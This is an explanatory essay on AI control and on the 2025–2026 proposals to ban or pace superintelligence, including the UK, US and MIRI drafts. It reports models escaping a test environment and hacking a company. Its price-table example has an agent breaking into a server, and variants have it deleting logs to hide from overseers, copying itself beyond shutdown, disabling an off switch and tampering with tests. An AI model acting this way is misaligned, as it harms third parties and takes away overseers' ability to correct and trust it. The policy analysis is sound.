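# What "safe and controlled" AI development means, and what evidence would show it

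## The call to prohibit superintelligence and the terms it uses

The Future of Life Institute's *Statement on Superintelligence* is a 30-word open letter published in October 2025. Its signatories call for "a prohibition on the development of superintelligence". They want it to stay in force until the public strongly supports going ahead and there is a broad consensus among scientists that development "will be done safely and controllably". According to a short preamble, many leading AI companies aim to build, within the coming decade, AI that can "significantly outperform all humans on essentially all cognitive tasks". The preamble also lists the organisers' concerns, which range from economic obsolescence and the loss of civil liberties to national security risks and human extinction. The text contains no legal definitions or end date, and it does not name a body to impose or lift the prohibition.

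The Future of Life Institute, which organised the call, is a non-profit founded in 2014 that campaigns against large-scale risks from powerful technologies. *Prominent Scientists, Faith Leaders, Policymakers and Artists Call for a Prohibition* (Hardin, 2026) lists the first signatories. They include Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, who shared the Turing Award, the highest prize in computing, and Stuart Russell, another prominent AI researcher. Apple co-founder Steve Wozniak, retired admiral Mike Mullen, President Obama's national security adviser Susan Rice, and Prince Harry and Meghan are also on the list. The right-wing commentators Steve Bannon and Glenn Beck signed too; according to Castanet's *Prince Harry, Meghan join call for ban on development of AI 'superintelligence'*, the organisers hoped such names would help them reach President Trump's supporters. Some researchers at OpenAI,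 Anthropic, Google DeepMind and Meta signed. *Open letter demands halt to superintelligence development*, from Stephen's Lighthouse, notes that the leaders of those companies did not.

The number of signatures has roughly doubled since the first weeks after the launch, when the Future of Life Institute's newsletter, *Over 65,000 Sign to Ban the Development of Superintelligence*, reported almost 65,000. The campaign group PauseAI gives a figure above 110,000, and the institute's list of open letters gives 134,015. The institute says it checks email addresses, filters out duplicates and has staff review the names, so the total is a fair measure of how many people agree, though few of the signatories are experts on AI.

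Two appeals from 2023 are easy to confuse with the 2025 Statement. In March 2023 the same institute asked all AI laboratories for a pause of at least six months in training anything more powerful than GPT-4, then OpenAI's newest model. The Statement sets no fixed period and does not cover existing kinds of AI. In May 2023 the Center for AI Safety's *Statement on AI Extinction Risk* said in one sentence that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority, like pandemics and nuclear war, but it asked for no particular measure.

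According to The Decoder's *The AI pause group is back with another warning about superintelligence*, the pause letter made headlines but had no effect on the industry's pace. The Center for AI Safety's *AI Extinction Statement Press Release* lists Sam Altman of OpenAI, Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind and Dario Amodei of Anthropic among the signatories of the extinction statement. In *New Statement Calls For Not Building Superintelligence For Now*, the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz places the 2025 text between these two. It is more prescriptive than the extinction statement, which names a priority, but he does not read it as a call to stop building ordinary AI.

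### How developers make a model, and why they have to test it

Frontier AI means the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time. Such a model is a neural network, a long series of simple arithmetic steps whose result depends on billions of adjustable numbers called parameters. Before training, the parameters are random and the output is gibberish.

Training begins with pretraining, which AFP's *Anthropic Boss Calls For AI Slowdown, Altman And Musk Agree* (2026) describes as the stage in which models absorb vast quantities of data. A training program feeds the network a stretch of text, and the network assigns a probability to every possible next fragment (a word or part of one). The program then adjusts each parameter very slightly to make the fragment that actually comes next more probable. It repeats this for trillions of fragments. Predicting text well takes a good deal of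 grammar, factual knowledge and reasoning, which the network learns during this process.

At this point the network can only continue a text. Developers train it further to turn it into an assistant, or into an agent that carries out tasks with little supervision. They train it on examples of good answers, and they also have it attempt tasks, score the attempts, and adjust the parameters to make high-scoring behaviour more likely.

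Engineers write code for all of this, but the code only sets out how to combine the numbers and how to adjust them. A reviewer can find the line in a payroll program that works out the tax, but no line in a model's code covers whether to break into a computer when that would help to finish a task. Any such tendency lies in the parameters, which the training program set and which researchers can only partly interpret. Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares give this great weight in arguing that superhuman AI built with present methods would kill everyone. International Business Times' *Five Leading AI Experts Warn Superintelligence Could Kill Humans* (2026) summarises their book's argument that neural networks are "grown" and that engineers cannot inspect what such a system plans to do. Amodei is far less pessimistic, but in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026) he too makes control depend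 partly on "how well we can look inside" a model.

Training strengthens whatever behavior earns a high score, which may not be what the developers intended. If a model is scored on whether a program passes a software test, it can earn a high score by repairing the program or by tampering with the test. Alignment is the degree to which an AI system pursues what its developers and users intend. A model can score well throughout training and still be poorly aligned.

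Developers therefore find out how a model behaves by running it. An evaluation is a structured test of what a model can do or how it behaves. For example, testers might place a model in a simulated company network and record whether it can break into the other machines. The result holds for the situations they tested. Extending it to other situations, or to a more capable model, requires a further argument.

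Training compute is the total number of arithmetic operations (FLOP) used to train a model. A common rule of thumb for pretraining is six operations per parameter per fragment of text, so a network of 100 billion parameters that trains on 10 trillion fragments needs about 6 × 10¹¹ × 10¹³ = 6 × 10²⁴ operations. A company can calculate this figure before it trains or tests the model, which makes it attractive to people who write rules. But it is only a rough guide to capability, since better methods produce more capable models with the same number of operations.

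### The events of 2026

When the institute released the Statement, both sides were arguing mostly about systems that did not yet exist. Business Standard's *From AI race to AI brakes* traces the change in 2026 to incidents in which existing models behaved unexpectedly on real computers. Recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems do the research that produces their more capable successors, underlies much of that year's debate.

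- June: Anthropic said that the world should have the option to slow or temporarily pause dangerous AI work, as Metz and Ghaffary recall in *More than 1,100 workers of AI firms calls on US govt*.
- Late July: OpenAI disclosed that models under test had escaped their test environment and hacked another company, which Gold (2026), in *Employees at the world’s biggest AI companies are calling for a slowdown*, links to the letter that followed a week later.
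- 28 July: more than 1,100 employees of frontier AI companies published *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), in which they asked the US government to support an international effort to build tools for slowing automated AI development.
- 8 September: the British MP Alex Sobel introduced a bill to prohibit superintelligence, and Perrigo (2026), in *The Growing Push to Ban Superintelligent AI*, reported on that bill and an American one.
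- The same week: Jacob Coxon, a researcher at Anthropic, resigned and accused Anthropic and OpenAI of "gambling with our lives".
- 12 September: Amodei argued in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026) that companies must slow the rate at which they improve their models.
- 24 September: world leaders at the United Nations had by this date called for pacing and coordination, to which the Future of Life Institute replied in Aguirre (2026), *World leaders at the UN call to rein in superintelligence race*.
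- Late September: six companies signed an accord with the White House on voluntary safety measures, which has no means of enforcement according to TVN24's *Apel w sprawie AI. Pionierzy chcą nowego organu*.
- About a month later: researchers from 34 countries called such voluntary commitments insufficient and asked for independent oversight.
- November: Amodei followed up his essay with principles for legislation and a list of steps that Anthropic had taken voluntarily.

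Most of the proposals on this list are for pacing, which means slowing the rate at which capabilities improve so that safety work and outside checks can keep up. Amodei wrote that it "does not mean halting model training or technical progress", as quoted in The Business Times article *Anthropic CEO urges slower AI development as Altman, Musk rally behind call*. Altman and Elon Musk, who runs the AI company xAI, said they agreed with him. The call was a change of position for Amodei, who says he saw little sense in slowing down in 2023, when models were too weak to act coherently on their own.

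The employees had asked for less than Amodei did. They wanted the means to slow down later if necessary. Mowshowitz, again writing as thezvi, stresses this distinction in *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter*. Diario TI's *Team Human reúne a creadores de YouTube para pedir límites* (2026) reports that the employees numbered 1,386 by 6 October, and warns against reading support for one appeal as support for another.

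Some advocates of a ban consider the pace of development irrelevant. In *Superintelligent AI is an extinction risk. We must ban it*, Miotti argues that approaching superintelligence more slowly would not reduce the threat of extinction. Miotti's non-profit, ControlAI, has circulated a draft bill to congressional offices in Washington.

### What the Statement leaves open

Critics attacked the Statement's lack of detail as soon as it appeared. The policy writer Dean Ball said that any workable version of it "would not feel nice to sign". Max Tegmark, the institute's president, replied that people had rightly demanded a ban on child labour before anyone had defined "child" or "labour". Ball answered that child labour rules are far easier to carry out. The blogger Scott Alexander defended the Statement by arguing that a declaration of values shows people how many others share their concern, and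 that specific plans can come afterwards. The Center for AI Safety took a similar view and described the Statement and the poll released with it as evidence of broad agreement. This is a reasonable defence of a petition, but it is of little use to a legislature, which has to say what it forbids and when the prohibition ends. Ball had joined OpenAI by July 2026 and signed the employees' letter that month. He wrote that he signed because the world needs a plan for how to slow down, even if it never has to.

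The Statement does not specify what would count as scientific consensus, including what share of experts must agree, how their agreement would be established, which sciences count, or whether researchers employed by AI companies do. The wording is also demanding, because scientists would have to agree that development *will* be done safely, which requires forecasting how companies and governments will behave as well as judging the engineering. Scientists are currently far from such agreement. Hinton thinks a 10% chance that AI kills everyone within a decade is "not an unreasonable estimate", and adds that nobody knows how to estimate it. Yann LeCun, who shared the Turing Award with Hinton and Bengio, declined to sign the researchers' letter of autumn 2026 and attributed the year's incidents mainly to engineering errors. Ball's sharpest objection was that he could not see how existing research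 would continue under a rule of "until proven safe", though the consensus would have to come from research.

The meaning of "superintelligence" is also unsettled. The preamble uses the usual definition, AI that greatly outperforms all humans at essentially all cognitive tasks. Hardin's announcement for the same institute uses the looser "most cognitive tasks", which a system could satisfy while people still outperformed it at many others. Miotti describes superintelligence as swarms of autonomous systems "which no human can control". If lack of control is part of the definition, a controllable superintelligence is a contradiction in terms, and the Statement's consensus condition could never be met. A definition based on capability leaves whether people can control a superintelligence as a question for evidence. President Trump uses the word more broadly, for artificial intelligence in general,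 as Common Dreams mentions in *Urgent Calls to Halt AI Race Grow*.

Even an agreed definition would describe a finished system, but a prohibition has to stop people before they finish one. Mowshowitz reads the Statement as forbidding any action with a substantial chance of bringing superintelligence about, so what it forbids depends on a forecast. He argued in 2025 that if the Statement's opponents were right that superintelligence was far off, a reasonable version of the prohibition would barely affect AI development for some years. Nine months later, the employees wrote that the leading companies believed they could be close to automating AI research. Anyone who accepts that has to expect the prohibition to restrict development much sooner.

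The signatories interpret "controllably" in different ways. Bengio wants systems that are "fundamentally incapable of harming people", whether through misalignment or misuse, while Russell describes the Statement as a proposal to require "adequate safety measures". Mowshowitz doubts that anyone can ever prove a superintelligence safe and would accept a very low risk. The actor Stephen Fry, who also signed, holds that people could by definition neither understand nor control such a power.

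The sentence can also be read as requiring control over the development itself, since that is what has to "be done" controllably. People might need to be able to set the speed of the work that leads to the finished system, instead of or as well as being able to direct, correct and stop that system. The employees wrote that the world lacks the tools for setting that speed. Brakel (2026), in *We must pressure AI companies*, had the same concern when he asked for immediate limits on recursive self-improvement, in reply to a joint statement by heads of state on the control of frontier models. A company could build a model that reliably obeys its operators and still be in a race that neither it nor any government can slow.

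## What it means for an AI system, or AI progress, to be under control

An AI system is under control when people can direct, correct, limit and stop it. AI progress is under control when people can decide whether and how fast AI capabilities advance. Having one kind of control does not give people the other. If a government halted all training, for example, existing models would be no easier to direct or correct.

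Researchers have mostly written about control of AI systems rather than AI progress, and their definitions lead to different verdicts even in a simple case. Suppose a company asks an AI agent to compile a table of wholesale prices, some of which are behind a login on another company's server. Nobody has told the agent whether it may break in. It uses a flaw in the server's software to get in, copies the prices and finishes the table. It would have shut down at any point if ordered to. The case is fictional, though it resembles what OpenAI's models did to another company in July 2026.

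### Definitions of a controlled system

*On Controllability of AI* (Yampolskiy, 2020) distinguishes four kinds of control by what a self-driving car does when its passenger tells it to stop.

- Under explicit control the car stops at once, even in the middle of a highway, because it takes the order almost literally.
- Under implicit control it uses some common sense and stops at the first safe place, perhaps the shoulder of the road.
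- Under aligned control it works out that the passenger probably wants a restroom and drives to the next rest stop.
- Under delegated control it does not wait for an order. It stops at a gym, because it believes that the passenger would benefit from a workout.

Each step down this list shifts more decisions from the passenger to the car. Yampolskiy finds none of these options satisfactory. A machine that follows orders literally is dangerous because people give ambiguous and sometimes malicious orders. Under delegated control, the machine is in charge, even if it treats people well.

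In *Assessing the Empirical Evidence for Loss of Control from Agentic General-Purpose AI*, Uuk, Koivula and colleagues (2026) set aside both ends of the list for this reason. They say developers have lost control when implicit or aligned control fails, meaning the developers can no longer reliably predict or steer what the system does.

The term "meaningful human control" comes from the debate about autonomous weapons, in which many governments agreed that humans must keep such control but few could define it. In *Meaningful Human Control over Autonomous Systems*, Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven (2018) observe that having a person present is not enough. Someone who presses a button whenever a light goes on is part of the process but has too little information and too few options to control it. They propose two conditions that a system must meet to be under meaningful human control.

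The tracking condition requires that a system demonstrably respond to the human moral reasons that matter in the situation, so that it would act differently if those reasons or the relevant facts were different. For example, an image classifier told wolves from huskies without a mistake, but researchers found that it was detecting snow in the background, so it would have called a husky in the snow a wolf. Similarly, a system can behave well in every case that anyone has checked without responding to the moral reasons that matter.

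The tracing condition requires at least one person who designs or uses the system to be in a position to understand its capabilities and possible effects, and that others may justifiably hold them responsible. It is modeled on the case of a drunk driver, who cannot drive properly at the moment of the crash but is responsible because of an earlier decision to drink. Neither the tracing condition nor the tracking condition requires a human to approve each action. The system can track the reasons of designers or legislators instead of the operator's, and those reasons can be bad, so a system under meaningful human control may still do harm.

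Corrigibility means that a system accepts correction and shutdown. Carey and colleagues describe a corrigible agent as one that follows a human overseer's instructions without inappropriately influencing them. The condition about influence matters because an agent could obey every order and still keep itself running by misleading the overseer about what it was doing. They mathematically define a variant they call shutdown instructability, and prove that an agent with this property shuts down when appropriate, preserves human autonomy and avoids harming its user.

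Corrigibility does not come automatically with good performance. Suppose an agent scores *R* for finishing its task, and someone shuts it down first with probability *p*. If it leaves the off switch alone, it scores (1 − *p*)*R* on average. If it disables the switch at a penalty of *c*, it scores *R* − *c*, which is higher whenever *pR* is greater than *c*. The same calculation applies to almost any task. This is an instance of instrumental convergence, the tendency for gaining resources, staying in operation and resisting interference to be useful steps towards nearly every goal. Developers therefore have to build in acceptance of shutdown separately.

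*Position: AI Safety Requires Effective Controllability* (2026) distinguishes alignment, which shapes what a system does by default, from controllability, which is whether someone's authority over the system still holds when that default is unsafe or disputed. It also acknowledges that controllability has some costs, such as needless interruptions, and raises the political problem of who gets to override the system.

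The International AI Safety Report 2026, written by a large group of experts under Yoshua Bengio, defines *loss* of control much more narrowly than Uuk and colleagues do. In its scenarios, one or more AI systems operate outside anyone's control, and regaining control is extremely costly or impossible. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* uses nearly the same definition, with "no clear path to regaining control", and explicitly includes cases in which people give control away. They might hand AI systems more and more important decisions, under competitive pressure or out of trust, until nobody can follow those decisions well enough to step in.

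The agent with the price table fares as follows.

| Definition | Is the agent under control? | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Explicit control | Yes | It did what the order said and disobeyed no other order. |
| Implicit control | No | Nobody with common sense reads a request for a table as permission to break in. |
| Aligned control | Probably not | The company presumably did not want a crime. If it would have welcomed one, the answer is yes. |
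| Delegated control | Not by people | The agent acted on its own judgement, so whatever control there was lay with the agent. |
| Meaningful human control | No | The owner's login made no difference to what the agent did, so tracking fails, even if some engineer understood the risk. |
| Corrigibility | Yes | It would have shut down on request, provided that it did not hide what it was doing. |
| Loss of control as Uuk and colleagues define it | No | The developers did not foresee the break-in and had not steered the agent away from it. |
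| Loss of control in the International AI Safety Report | Yes | One order would have ended the episode. |

The agent passes tests of how it responds to orders but fails tests of what it does without them. Neither kind of test is enough on its own. A shutdown order helps only after somebody notices a problem, and an agent can copy a price list in seconds. But people who can stop an agent can also retrain it, whereas they have no remedy if they later find a fault in an agent that behaves well but refuses all correction. A powerful system should count as controlled only if it behaves well without instructions and obeys when someone intervenes.

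Small changes to the story reverse the conclusions. If the agent deletes the server's access records to hide the break-in from its overseer, it is no longer corrigible. If it leaves copies of itself on other machines, beyond the reach of any shutdown order, it comes close to the loss of control described in the International AI Safety Report. If the company orders the break-in and the agent refuses because it is illegal, explicit control fails, but meaningful human control may well hold, since the agent is responding to the lawmakers' reasons.

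It therefore helps to treat loss of control as a matter of degree. Uuk and colleagues adopt a scale that measures how severe the consequences are and how hard they are to interrupt. The price table is a "deviation", low on both measures. If the same break-in had disabled a hospital's network but a single order had still ended it, it would be a "bounded" loss of control. Only a "strict" loss, both severe and hard to interrupt, matches what people usually fear when they talk about AI escaping human control.

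Whether an AI system is under control also depends on whose control is meant. *Reframing AI Loss of Control* (Chin, Chiodo and colleagues, 2026) defines control as the ability to set plausible goals and reliably achieve them, so one party can have it while another loses it. The company that wanted a price table got one, but the company that owned the server could not keep its data private, as it wanted to. On this view, AI far less capable than a superintelligence can already reduce people's control, and a system's obedience to its operator gives everyone else little assurance that they will keep theirs.

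### Could anyone control a superintelligent agent?

These definitions assume that people can notice an error, understand it and act in time. Anthony Aguirre of the Future of Life Institute argues that nobody could do this with a superintelligence. In the summary of his paper *Control Inversion* (2025), he writes that meaningful human control requires people to be able to comprehend the system, change its goals, set limits on its behaviour, override its decisions and shut it down in an emergency. His argument concerns agents that combine autonomy, generality and intelligence at or above the best human level, which he describes in *Keep the Future Human* (2023). It does not cover systems that excel at only one task or that work only under constant supervision.

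Aguirre argues that controlling an agent whose goals differ from one's own is a contest, and that people would lose it to one that is faster and better at strategy, whatever restrictions they began with. Even perfect alignment would not solve this, he says, because the gap in speed and complexity would still make human control meaningless. He adds that competition makes control harder to keep, since companies that wait for human approval fall behind those that delegate decisions to AI.

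Aguirre supports the claim about alignment with an analogy, which the newsletter Import AI retells. A chief executive lives at one fiftieth of the speed of the company, so during an eight-hour night, 400 hours pass for the staff, or ten ordinary working weeks. The staff mean well, but they cannot wait that long for every signature, so they find ways to make decisions without the executive, who keeps the title but loses the power. He expects that whoever builds superintelligence first likewise "would not control or possess it for long if at all", which would make the race to build it self-defeating.

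The strongest answer to Aguirre is that an agent's goals, unlike an employee's, are not given in advance. Uuk and colleagues hold that a system that robustly pursues its developers' intentions stays controllable, which Aguirre denies. Staff go around a slow boss because they care more about sales, careers and deadlines than about the boss's authority. A developer could in principle build an agent that puts keeping people informed and in charge ahead of finishing quickly. Such an agent would use its speed to prepare decisions for people and would then wait for them. Yampolskiy, who does not believe that full control is possible, quotes several researchers who think along these lines. One of them, Baumann, points out that a designer of artificial agents, unlike an employer, has complete freedom to set their goals and internal structure.

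People can control a machine that acts faster than they do if they have shaped and checked what it responds to. For example, airliners carry collision avoidance systems that react faster than pilots can. Pilots defer to these systems by default in a split-second emergency but can override them. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven use this arrangement to show how pilots and designers can share responsibility.

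This answer responds to the slow-executive analogy better than to the rest of Aguirre's case. It assumes that developers can give a model the goals they choose and verify that they have done so. Engineers specify what a collision avoidance system does, but training a frontier model rewards results, and the tendencies that produce those results are hard to inspect. If the agent's goals are slightly wrong, people who depend on its good intentions cannot correct the mistake, which is why Aguirre insists that alignment and control are different. He allows that a controlled superintelligence might be possible in theory, through formally verified systems whose abilities developers expand gradually and with extreme care, but this would need "a near-complete reversal of current priorities and practices". The main dispute is therefore whether developers would get good evidence about an agent's goals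 before giving it power, and the argument from competition is a strong reason to doubt that they would.

Chin and colleagues think people might keep control over the things they care about, such as a reliable food supply, without directly controlling AI systems. But by their definition, people must also be able to change their goals, so someone who gets everything they asked for last year but cannot now ask for something else is not in control.

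In *AI Takeover and Human Disempowerment*, Bales treats the step from AI systems gaining power to humans losing it as one that needs its own argument. The forms of disempowerment Bales discusses include domination, in which AI systems exercise power over people; incapacitation, in which they undermine people's ability to get what they want; and disenfranchisement, in which they play the main part in deciding humanity's future. Aguirre's executive suffers only disenfranchisement. That is a real loss, but it is compatible with a comfortable life, and showing that superintelligence would disenfranchise its makers does not show that it would harm them.

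### Recursive self-improvement and the pace of progress

Aguirre also expects AI to progress from roughly human level to superintelligence much faster than most people assume, because even modestly superhuman systems could improve AI in several ways at once, a process known as recursive self-improvement.

AI research is a cycle. Someone proposes a change to the model or its training, writes the code, runs an experiment, studies the result and proposes the next change. The number of skilled researchers, and the hours they can work, limit how often a company can complete the cycle. Once models can do these steps, the company can run thousands of copies day and night. The better model they produce then speeds up the next cycle.

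A made-up example shows why this could outrun oversight. Suppose one generation of models takes twelve months to develop, and each generation halves the time needed for the next. The later generations take six months, three months, six weeks and so on, so they all arrive within two years of the start, however many there are. A four-month safety review fits into the twelve-month and six-month intervals, but not into the three-month one or any after it.

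Nobody knows whether real development would speed up like this. Experiments need computers and take time, and work that still needs people limits the speedup. If the steps happen in sequence and people still do a tenth of the work at their old pace, automating the rest can make the whole process at most ten times faster. But much of that tenth may be people checking what the models have done, in which case a company in a race can gain the most speed by dropping the checks.

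Having models write the code and design the experiments creates a problem besides speed: staff understand less about how the next model was developed, and they depend on the models to report honestly. Controlling progress then depends on controlling the models that do the research. An agent that would break into a server to finish a price table might also tamper with a test to make its successor look better.

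Amodei wrote in September 2026 that AI had been advancing drastically faster since about that summer, mainly because it was increasingly able to build the next generation of AI. He concluded that companies should pursue recursive self-improvement "very carefully, if at all". *Pacing the Frontier*, published by employees in July, was more cautious about the size of the acceleration, calling it hard to predict, but described a real risk that capabilities would outgrow people's ability to understand or control the resulting systems.

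The employees asked only for US support of an international effort to develop pacing tools, not for anyone to slow down now. They wanted the option to buy time to address new risks, develop security measures and strengthen oversight. They explained that no company or country can easily use this option alone, because each is under intense pressure not to slow down while others continue. Many of the signatories who said the industry lacked a way to slow down were leading it, including Amodei and the chief scientists of OpenAI, Meta AI and Thinking Machines. In a comment beside his signature, John Schulman of Thinking Machines said he wanted the companies to start designing such mechanisms voluntarily, before the government became involved.

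Amodei, who wants companies to slow down already, means by pacing that they take adequate time to align and safeguard their models, and that outside evaluators confirm it. This definition does not fix a speed. The pace depends on how long the safety work and the checks take, so much rests on who decides what is "adequate". His plan has three parts:

- embedded evaluators, outside assessors who work inside each company with access like that of an employee
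- coordination among companies in democratic countries on safety standards and on limits to the rate of unchecked progress, some of which would need government support because it is legally difficult
- an attempt at coordination with authoritarian governments, as far as compliance can be verified.

He thought that even an extra year or two before models reach critical levels of capability could greatly reduce the danger if companies spent it on alignment.

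Fast progress can still be under control. Chin and colleagues describe control as a loop of sensing what is happening, deciding what to do and intervening, and the loop fails if any part fails. Applied to AI development, this means that progress is under control if people can see where it is heading and can slow it when they decide to, and that even slow progress would be out of control if nobody could stop it.

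AI progress becomes uncontrolled if nobody can slow it. A company might stop training after evaluators find a serious fault, but its competitors would continue to advance the frontier. Governments might all want to slow down, but each might refuse to go first because it couldn't check that the others had complied. The tools the employees asked for and the coordination Amodei proposed are attempts to address these problems.

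Progress also becomes uncontrolled if nobody can tell that it should slow down. A government with full legal power to halt training might never use it, because the most capable models are running inside companies where no outsider has examined them, or because those models behave well whenever they recognise a test. Embedded evaluators are meant to detect when a slowdown is needed, but their reviews could take too long. If a review takes four months and a new generation arrives every three months, they would warn about a model after its successor had replaced it.

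## What a ban would stop and what it would allow

A ban on superintelligence would leave most present uses of AI alone, but it would stop or slow much of the work companies now do to improve their best models. Three texts set out what such a ban would cover: a British bill, an American bill, and a draft international agreement from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), the non-profit where Yudkowsky and Soares work. All three restrict work leading up to superintelligence as well as the finished system, and how much AI development could continue depends mainly on the limits on that earlier work.

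### The UK bill

Alex Sobel's bill began as the *Artificial Superintelligence Security Bill*, a draft by Miotti's campaign group, ControlAI. The draft defines a superintelligence as an AI system that "can cause serious damage to the security of the United Kingdom" because it is able to "neutralise, displace, circumvent, subvert, or render ineffective" the armed forces, the Government, the intelligence services and the police.

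This definition depends on whether a system could defeat the authorities, not on its computing power, its intentions or how it compares with humans. A program that outperformed every living mathematician would not count as a superintelligence if it posed no threat to the state. A system with poor general knowledge would count if it could paralyse the police and the army, as would a system that could defeat the authorities but reliably obeyed them.

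The bill also covers three kinds of "precursor":

- Resources are measurable inputs, and the bill names computing power. Large suppliers would have to record who uses their computing power, how much and, as far as they know, for what purpose. The bill sets no upper limit on it.
- Skills are four abilities: breaking into computer systems, manipulating people into harmful acts, acquiring money, and developing high-risk technology such as biological weapons. They count if the system can use them independently, with people doing little more than supplying access or following its directions. The Home Secretary would have to prescribe precautions against improving these skills, such as filtering the training data.
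- Accelerants are research goals that would make superintelligence much more feasible. The bill names one, automated AI research, in which AI systems influence the aims or methods and no person approves each main stage in advance.

It would be an offence to develop a superintelligence or to facilitate its development, either intentionally or with reckless disregard for the risk. Facilitation would include automated AI research and work designed to materially improve a precursor skill, so a prosecutor would not have to show that the defendant was close to developing a superintelligence. An individual could go to prison for life. A company could face a fine of £18 million or 10% of its worldwide turnover, whichever is greater. The court would have to order the destruction of the models and data involved unless it needed them as evidence.

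Suppose a security company trains an agent to break into its clients' networks, with their permission, so the clients can fix the weaknesses. An agent that does this well could also break in without permission, so the training improves a precursor skill, and the bill does not accept a good purpose as a defence. The same problem arises with an agent that runs an online shop, because the ability to earn enough to hire staff or rent computers is also a listed precursor skill. Read literally, the bill would make it a crime to train either agent to do its job much better without supervision.

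The recklessness offence matters more for frontier companies, because they mostly aim at general ability, and a model that improves at programming tends to improve at hacking too. The bill presumes a substantial risk wherever the work has materially improved a precursor skill, but the prosecution would still have to show that the developer neglected that risk, or went ahead where a reasonable person with the same knowledge would have stopped. A company that had followed the prescribed precautions could argue that it had done neither. No minister has written those precautions yet. They could be mild enough to let frontier training continue on filtered data or strict enough to end it in Britain, though the bill requires the minister to keep them proportionate to the risk and to justify them to Parliament.

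People could keep using existing assistants, because running a model that has only precursor skills would not be an offence. But even if a company had broken no rule, the Home Secretary could order it to restrict or stop using a model whose skills posed, or were close to posing, a material risk to national security. The order could last six months, and the Home Secretary could renew it.

The offences apply only to activities in the United Kingdom, so an American company that trained its models entirely in the United States would commit no offence. Google DeepMind, which has its headquarters in London, would probably fall under the bill even if its computers were abroad, because the bill covers an activity when a substantial part of the organisational steps takes place in the United Kingdom. To extend the ban beyond the United Kingdom, ministers would have to seek an international prohibition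 and hold at least one ministerial meeting on the subject every six months.

The bill has little chance of becoming law. On the day it was introduced, Figueiredo's *UK govt won't back ban on superintelligent AI* (2026) reported that the government would not support it but was considering narrower measures against national security risks. It is a private member's bill, and Pinsent Masons' *Lawmakers seek ban on ‘superintelligent’ AI* explains that such bills very rarely become law because Parliament gives them so little time. Members often propose them to draw attention to an issue, according to MLex's *UK proposed law to ban superintelligent AI published by campaign group* (2026). The House of Commons listed the bill's second reading, the first debate on its principles, for 13 November 2026, though a listing does not guarantee a debate.

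### The US bill

Senator Bernie Sanders, an independent from Vermont, and Representative Greg Casar, a Texas Democrat, introduced the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act in late September 2026. The bill would permanently ban superintelligence and place a temporary pause on other advanced systems. Whether a system is banned depends mainly on how it compares with people, and the sponsors have described that comparison in two ways.

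*The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, Sanders and Casar's one-page summary of the bill, describes AI whose abilities "match or exceed" those of humans "across a broad range of domains or tasks". Their press release, reprinted in Orlando Advocate's *Sanders, Casar Introduce Legislation to Create New Federal Agency*, instead uses "exceeds" and "across most domains". A system that equalled people at a third of all cognitive work and surpassed them at none would arguably meet the summary's definition, but it would not meet the press release's.

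The bill itself appears to use the narrower wording. The Associated Press received the bill before anyone else, and its report, published in the Los Angeles Times as *Sen. Bernie Sanders unveils bill to ban artificial superintelligence*, describes AI that "exceeds human cognitive ability". Two Hong Kong reports on the bill's contents, HK01's *美國民主黨擬推法案永久禁超級AI 違規比照核武級可囚20年* and The Standard's *Democrat calls for AI development pause and superintelligence ban*, describe AI that surpasses humans in most fields. All three reports paraphrase the clause, so they are stronger evidence for the choice of "exceed" over "match" than for the exact wording.

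The summary also covers a system that "can easily be modified to exhibit" such abilities. The press release and these reports don't include that phrase. It would matter a good deal, because a developer can often make a model more capable by giving it better tools or more time to work.

Both of the sponsors' versions of the American bill add a second test to the comparison with humans. A system meets this test if it is capable of disempowering humanity, including by overthrowing the US government. The test resembles the British definition.

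Like the British bill, the Casar-Sanders bill covers precursors to superintelligence. Roll Call's *AI ‘superintelligence’ ban proposed by Casar, Sanders* (2026) lists the ability to help design nuclear, chemical or biological weapons, to deceive humans, and to modify its own functions among the capabilities that qualify a system. HK01 adds evading shutdown, unauthorised cyberattacks and recursive self-improvement. The bill's treatment of systems with these capabilities is less clear. HK01 reports that it forbids them along with superintelligence, but the sponsors' summary says a new federal agency would supervise "the removal of dangerous capabilities", which suggests that a company could retrain the model and keep it.

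The pause would apply to systems that took at least 10²⁵ operations to train, and The Standard reports that the head of the new Department of Artificial Intelligence would adjust this threshold every year. Until the department was fully staffed and had issued safety rules, companies could not train, modify or fine-tune such systems or deploy unreleased ones. Development could then resume under supervision, with companies submitting plans before they began and getting approval before public release. Casar stressed that the bill would not pause all AI and spoke hopefully of medical breakthroughs.

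The pause has no fixed length, and a president who disliked the law could prolong it by failing to staff the department. If a ban on modifying covered systems applied to released models, a company that found a dangerous fault could not retrain the model to remove it. Unless the bill makes an exception for such repairs, the company would have to withdraw the model or rely on filters around it.

President Trump has made the word "superintelligence" ambiguous. In September he told the United Nations General Assembly that US documents would use "super intelligence" in place of "artificial intelligence", because "artificial" makes it sound fake. Common Dreams' *Sanders, Casar Unveil Bill to Ban AI Superintelligence* remarks that he seemed unaware of the word's established meaning. An executive order of 29 September then told federal agencies to use the new name for all AI. The law firm Arnold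 & Porter notes that the order didn't change the legal definition of AI. A bill with its own definition of superintelligence would therefore keep its meaning, but voters could easily misunderstand a proposal to ban "superintelligence" while the government uses the word for all AI, including chatbots.

The Senate sent its version, S. 5493, to the Commerce Committee, and the House sent H.R. 10538 to the Oversight Committee. Tom's Guide's *A new bill could ban powerful AI in the US* reported that the bill was still in committee after the November elections, in which Democrats won control of both chambers. Representative Yassamin Ansari, an original House sponsor, wants to make it a priority from the first day of the new Congress in January 2027. The sponsors will have to reintroduce it then, because unfinished bills lapse when a Congress ends. Trump could veto it. His Executive Order 14409 already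 rules out mandatory licensing before release, and the bill would require something close to such licensing.

### MIRI's draft agreement

MIRI has drafted an international agreement that the United States and China would lead. The draft has no legal force. Its restrictions are based mainly on training compute. It would ban any training run above 10²⁴ operations and have inspectors monitor runs between 10²² and 10²⁴. People could keep using existing models, including those trained with far more than 10²⁴ operations.

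A network of 20 billion parameters reaches MIRI's limit of 10²⁴ operations after training on about 8 trillion fragments of text. MIRI would forbid the earlier example of a 100-billion-parameter network, which needs 6 × 10²⁴ operations, but that run would fall below the American bill's threshold for a pause. DeepSeek-R1, a Chinese model that anyone has been able to download since January 2025, took about 4 × 10²⁴ operations, which is four times MIRI's limit and less than half the American threshold.

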